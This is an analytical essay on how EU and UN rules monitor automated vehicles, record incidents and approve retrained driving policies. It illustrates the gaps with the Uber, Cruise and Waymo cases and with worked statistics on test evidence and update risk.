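*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists 17 occurrences that a car must record while driving itself. They include a detected collision, the start of emergency braking or swerving, a system failure, a request to a remote operator, and a "minimal risk manoeuvre", in which the car tries to stop somewhere safe. For each one, the car stores the reason, the date, the time to within a second, its position, and the software version. It needs to store ordinary lane changes only if they happen in the 30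 seconds before something more serious.

This log has one line per event. It shows that the car began emergency braking at 21:58:02, but not how the policy had interpreted the scene before then.

The UN rules also require a more detailed recording around each serious event, with camera images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, explain that an ordinary crash recorder is not enough because it typically saves data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist may not be. They advised the UK government on a recorder that would also capture such collisions, along with the state of the system and its surroundings. Investigators could then compare the car's behaviour with the claims in its safety case.

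Crash-recorder triggers remain a weak point in incident reporting. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a paper from the carmakers' and suppliers' associations, explains that the UN reporting thresholds depend partly on these triggers, and calls several of those used in lorries unreliable signs of a crash. A new UN group on crash recorders, which was due to first meet on 30 November 2026, would look at making triggers more sensitive and helping data survive a fire.

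### What manufacturers must report

The EU rules set three deadlines:

| What happened | When the manufacturer must report it |
|---|---|
| A collision with the system driving, in which someone needs medical assistance, an airbag deploys or damage exceeds a threshold | Without delay |
| A problem the manufacturer needs to remedy, such as driving outside the operational design domain or failing to reach a safe stop | Within one month |
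| All of the above, plus user errors, tampering, maintenance problems and requests for help after a failure | Every year, as totals per hour or per kilometre |

Yearly figures can hide the effect of an update. Suppose a fleet makes 10 emergency stops per 100,000 km for eleven months, then 20 per 100,000 km in the twelfth, after an update. If it drives the same distance each month, the yearly average is 10.8. An authority would see an 8% rise, although the current software makes emergency stops twice as often as the old version. Authorities can ask for the data behind a report, and they should ask for it broken down by software version.

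The yearly report must also show that the car performs as well as it did in the assessment before sale, and explain how the manufacturer has dealt with newly discovered problems. Crashes are too rare to reveal a decline in performance quickly, so researchers look for more frequent warning signs. GlobalAutoRegs summarises European Commission research on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly identified the crash 88% of the time.

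A warning sign that appears before most crashes can still be a poor guide to whether a particular event will lead to one. Suppose the sign appears in 90% of the moments before a crash and 10% of other moments, and one moment in 10,000 precedes a crash. Only about one warning in 1,100 would then be followed by a crash. But the number of warnings could help a manufacturer compare two software versions, provided the link between warnings and crashes is the same for both.

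### Who investigates, and what happens to the safety case

The manufacturer does most of the investigating. It holds the recordings, decides what caused each event and writes the report. In principle, it also uses each finding to update the safety case. For example, if a car detected a cyclist late and hit them, engineers would check which claim in the safety case was wrong, add the situation to the hazard analysis and the tests, and decide whether to retrain the policy or restrict where it drives.

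Manufacturers may also decide to change nothing. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of guidance that the European Commission proposed in May 2026, manufacturers would analyse every occurrence but would not have to carry out every corrective action they identify. They would weigh the consequences of the problem against the effects of a change. This is sensible for a learned policy, because retraining carries its own risks, but it leaves a company to judge whether its own product needs fixing. An authority should at least see the reasons for each decision not to act.

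The road safety group ETSC wants a separate EU agency to investigate serious collisions involving automated and assisted driving and publish its findings. In *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, ETSC says that road transport kills around 20,000 people a year in the EU but has more fragmented oversight than other forms of transport, which kill far fewer.

Much of this system is not yet in operation. In April 2026, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* described safety assessment of cars in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN drafting group lists the practical side of monitoring as future work.

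### Uber, 2018: a hazard nobody had designed for

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulators, reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 43 mph, the car was then more than 100 metres away from her, and hard braking could have stopped it in under 30 metres.

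Uber's software repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not detect that she was crossing. The engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. When it finally recognised an emergency, it waited a second before braking, a delay meant to prevent false alarms.

The crash involved an ordinary hazard, a person crossing where there was no crosswalk, which a basic hazard analysis would have included. The NTSB also found that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The company relied on the person at the wheel as its runtime monitor, and she was looking at her phone. Recordings from a camera pointed at its operators could have shown the company that this monitoring was unreliable, but it rarely checked them.

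The EU's list of occurrences would have captured little of this crash. The log might have contained the start of emergency operation and the collision, both within about the last second. The repeated misclassification, which explains the crash, is not on the list.

### Cruise, 2023: a safe stop that was not safe

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise explained in its recall report to the US regulator, NHTSA, that its software could try to pull over after a crash when it should have stayed where it was. The taxi had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact.

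The safety case lacked evidence about the car's fallback, which was to pull over after a collision. Pulling over is usually a good response to a minor collision, but the safety case needed to show that the car could tell when someone might be underneath it. More road testing was unlikely to reveal this gap, so someone had to identify the hazard in advance. Cruise estimated that a similar collision could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its fleet had driven roughly five million miles without a driver. At those rates, the fleet had between a 5% and a 39% chance of encountering at least one such collision over that distance.

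Monitoring caught this failure, since Cruise had video and its staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company's first written report to NHTSA didn't mention the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and in 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

An event log alone could also have misled an investigator. Under the EU's list, it would show a collision, then the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre, then a minimal risk condition reached, which are the same entries a correct response would produce. The camera images that the UN rules require are therefore an improvement, although seven seconds may not cover a long sequence and the cameras may not capture the area under the car.

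### Waymo, 2025: breaking the law without a crash

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 a bystander in Atlanta filmed a Waymo taxi driving around one as children got off, and NHTSA opened an investigation. By late November, the Austin school district had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo taxis, some of them after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles. A software recall is usually a formally reported update that doesn't require a garage visit. The district recorded more violations after the recall, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation.

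School buses are a known hazard with a clear legal rule, so this failure was foreseeable rather than an unexpected rare event. The tests evidently did not cover enough of the ways a stopped bus can appear, such as from a side road or with its lights partly hidden. The first update passed whatever tests Waymo had added, but that was not enough to fix the problem.

The public evidence came from outside Waymo, from a phone and from cameras on the buses. Waymo may have had internal warnings too, but its crash statistics could not have revealed the problem, because the cars hadn't hit a child. The EU's 17 occurrences might not have revealed it either, because a car that wrongly classifies passing a bus as allowed does not brake hard, report a failure or request help.

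The most serious gap in monitoring learned policies is that a recorder triggered when the policy detects a difficulty will miss mistakes the policy does not detect. Manufacturers can reduce this gap by having people, or a separate program, check random samples of ordinary driving against traffic law. Authorities can also collect reports from schools, police and emergency services, whose staff see the car from the outside.

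### Why retraining is harder to check than a code patch

When programmers fix a conventional program, they can list the lines they changed, trace which other parts depend on them, and focus their tests on those parts. Retraining a neural network, however, adjusts weights that the network uses in many situations.

Consider a toy policy that stops when this score reaches 1:

score = 0.6 × flashing red lights + 0.5 × large stationary vehicle ahead

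Each feature runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (clearly visible). A school bus with its lights half hidden scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so the car drives past. Engineers add more school buses to the training data, and the first weight rises from 0.6 to 1. The bus now scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the car stops.

But a breakdown truck on the hard shoulder, with its lights flashing and the lane clear, used to score 0.6 and now also scores 1, so the car will stop for it in the middle of a motorway. Nobody changed the training examples for breakdown trucks. An engineer can see the problem at once in a model with two weights, but with a billion weights, the only practical way to find it is for somebody to think of testing breakdown trucks.

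An update can improve the average result while introducing new failures, so an assessor needs to know how many failures it fixed and how many it introduced. If the old version fails 100 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 80, including 30 that the old version passed, the update has fixed 50 failures and introduced 30.

The same difficulty affects investigations, which is part of Japan's concern about end-to-end systems. If engineers don't know what caused a crash, they can confirm that the retrained car handles a reconstruction of it, but they can't show that they have removed the cause.

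### How many old miles still count

Suppose a version of a driving system has driven 275 million miles without a death, enough to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is at most 1.09 per 100 million miles. The developer retrains it, then runs both versions on recorded drives and finds that they behave the same in 98% of miles. The number of old miles that count as evidence for the new version depends on what the developer can assume about the other 2%.

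**The changes made nothing more dangerous.** All 275 million miles count, and the new version needs no further driving to support the same limit.

**Nothing is known about the changed behaviour.** The old miles still provide an upper bound on the risk in the unchanged 98%, but no evidence about the rest. Crediting the new version with 98% of the old miles would be wrong, because the changed 2% could contain nearly all the danger. To show that situations in that 2% add no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving overall, the new version would need another 275 million miles of ordinary driving.

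Only 2% of that driving would test anything new, however. If the developer can seek out the changed situations, it needs far fewer miles:

275 million × 0.02 = 5.5 million miles

Adding the two limits gives an upper limit of 2.18 deaths per 100 million miles, with at least 90% confidence. This claim is looser than the original, but the developer can support it with a fiftieth of the driving.

The 98% is the weak point because recorded traffic cannot react when the new version brakes earlier, and the comparison omits situations too rare to appear in the recordings. The second assumption is the safer default after retraining, and a developer who prefers the first should have to justify it.

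### Testing, releasing and approving an update

Developers usually start with a regression suite, a collection of scenarios that every new version must pass. After each incident they add a scenario, ideally with many variations in light, speed and position. The suite is good at catching old problems that return. It becomes less informative as developers use it to choose between versions, which is another reason for authorities to keep some scenarios secret.

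The new version can then run in "shadow mode", where it plans a path on real roads while another version or a person drives. A staged release to a small part of the fleet follows. If a fleet the size of Waymo's tried an update on 1% of its cars for a week, those cars would drive about 40,000 miles. A new fault that occurs once in 10,000 miles would almost certainly appear in that time, but one that occurs once in a million miles would have only a 4% chance of appearing. Staging therefore protects the public well against frequent faults, but it protects against rare ones mainly by limiting how many cars have them at first.

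Approval rules for updates come from an older idea of software, in which engineers can separate the braking software from the radio. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer assigns an identification number to the software relevant to the approval, and its update procedures must meet UN Regulation 156. If it seeks a new approval to distinguish software versions, it can agree with the authority to avoid repeating tests where possible. An end-to-end policy can't be separated this way because every weight is relevant to the approval, so any retraining changes the approved item.

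Approving every version afresh would delay safety fixes, but approving only the company's update process would let a driving policy change completely without outside testing. The UN group has listed updates and their thresholds as future work. The Netherlands favours approving the process in its proposed AI management system, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises. A reasonable compromise would be for the authority to accept small updates on the manufacturer's evidence but run new tests when the share of changed behaviour or the number of newly failed scenarios exceeds a fixed limit.

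### The public road as a laboratory

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that European regulators have postponed the problem of approving systems they cannot inspect rather than solved it. He identifies three changes in the 2022 regulation: operational design domains limit where the car can drive, scenario tests judge the whole system rather than its parts, and road testing and surveillance after sale remove the boundary between testing a car and using it.

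He starts from the sociologist Jenna Burrell's three reasons why algorithms are opaque: companies keep them secret, most people lack the skills to read them, and machine learning does not follow human reasoning. He adds a fourth, that some behaviour emerges only when a car meets other people on an open road. No laboratory could fully reveal this behaviour, so the uncertainty remains after approval. He sees the result as an experiment on the public, in which regulators keep adjusting both the technology and the rules.

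The regulation requires manufacturers to show, before approval, that a car is free of unreasonable risk. That requirement can be a real test for frequent errors. But Eriksson is right about deaths, which are too rare for road testing to measure their rate in a practical amount of time. Even an excellent regulator would have to approve a car before knowing its death rate, or never approve it. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the experiment of putting the car on public roads has limits, good records and someone with the power to stop it.

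One reply is that aviation also learned from accidents, and few people would call air travel an experiment on the public. The comparison holds better in some respects than in others.

Passenger aircraft change slowly, so a lesson from one crash applies to thousands of later flights by nearly identical aircraft. A driving policy may change within weeks. Lessons from its record remain useful as test scenarios, but its crash-free miles lose value as evidence with each retraining. Fast updates also let a company correct a whole fleet overnight. By contrast, a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed with the same fault less than five months after the first. Waymo's school-bus updates show that a fast fix may be incomplete.

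A single aircraft accident can kill hundreds of people, while most car crashes kill one or none, so fewer people die for each lesson learned on the road. But cars also come close to far more people, and the EU limits this exposure by capping registrations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) explains that its scheme for driverless vehicles allows at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. If each car drove 50,000 miles a year, 1,500 of them would cover 75 million miles. At the rate Cruise estimated for its dragging fault, they would have about one to eight such collisions a year. The cap therefore limits the harm while leaving a fleet large enough to learn from. The 2026 amendment removes the cap only for automated parking, a sensible place to start because speeds may not exceed 30 km/h and mistakes do the least damage.

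Airline passengers choose to fly, but Elaine Herzberg, the woman in San Francisco and the children getting off school buses had not chosen to ride in a driverless car. Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with drunk or distracted drivers either, so lack of individual consent cannot rule out a system that would make them safer. But it strengthens their claim to know what is happening. A government must see the evidence before it can accept a risk on the public's behalf, and the public must be able to see the results to hold the government to account. In the United States, companies must file crash reports, which NHTSA publishes with some details withheld. Under the EU's rules, reports go to authorities and the Commission, but nobody is required to publish them.
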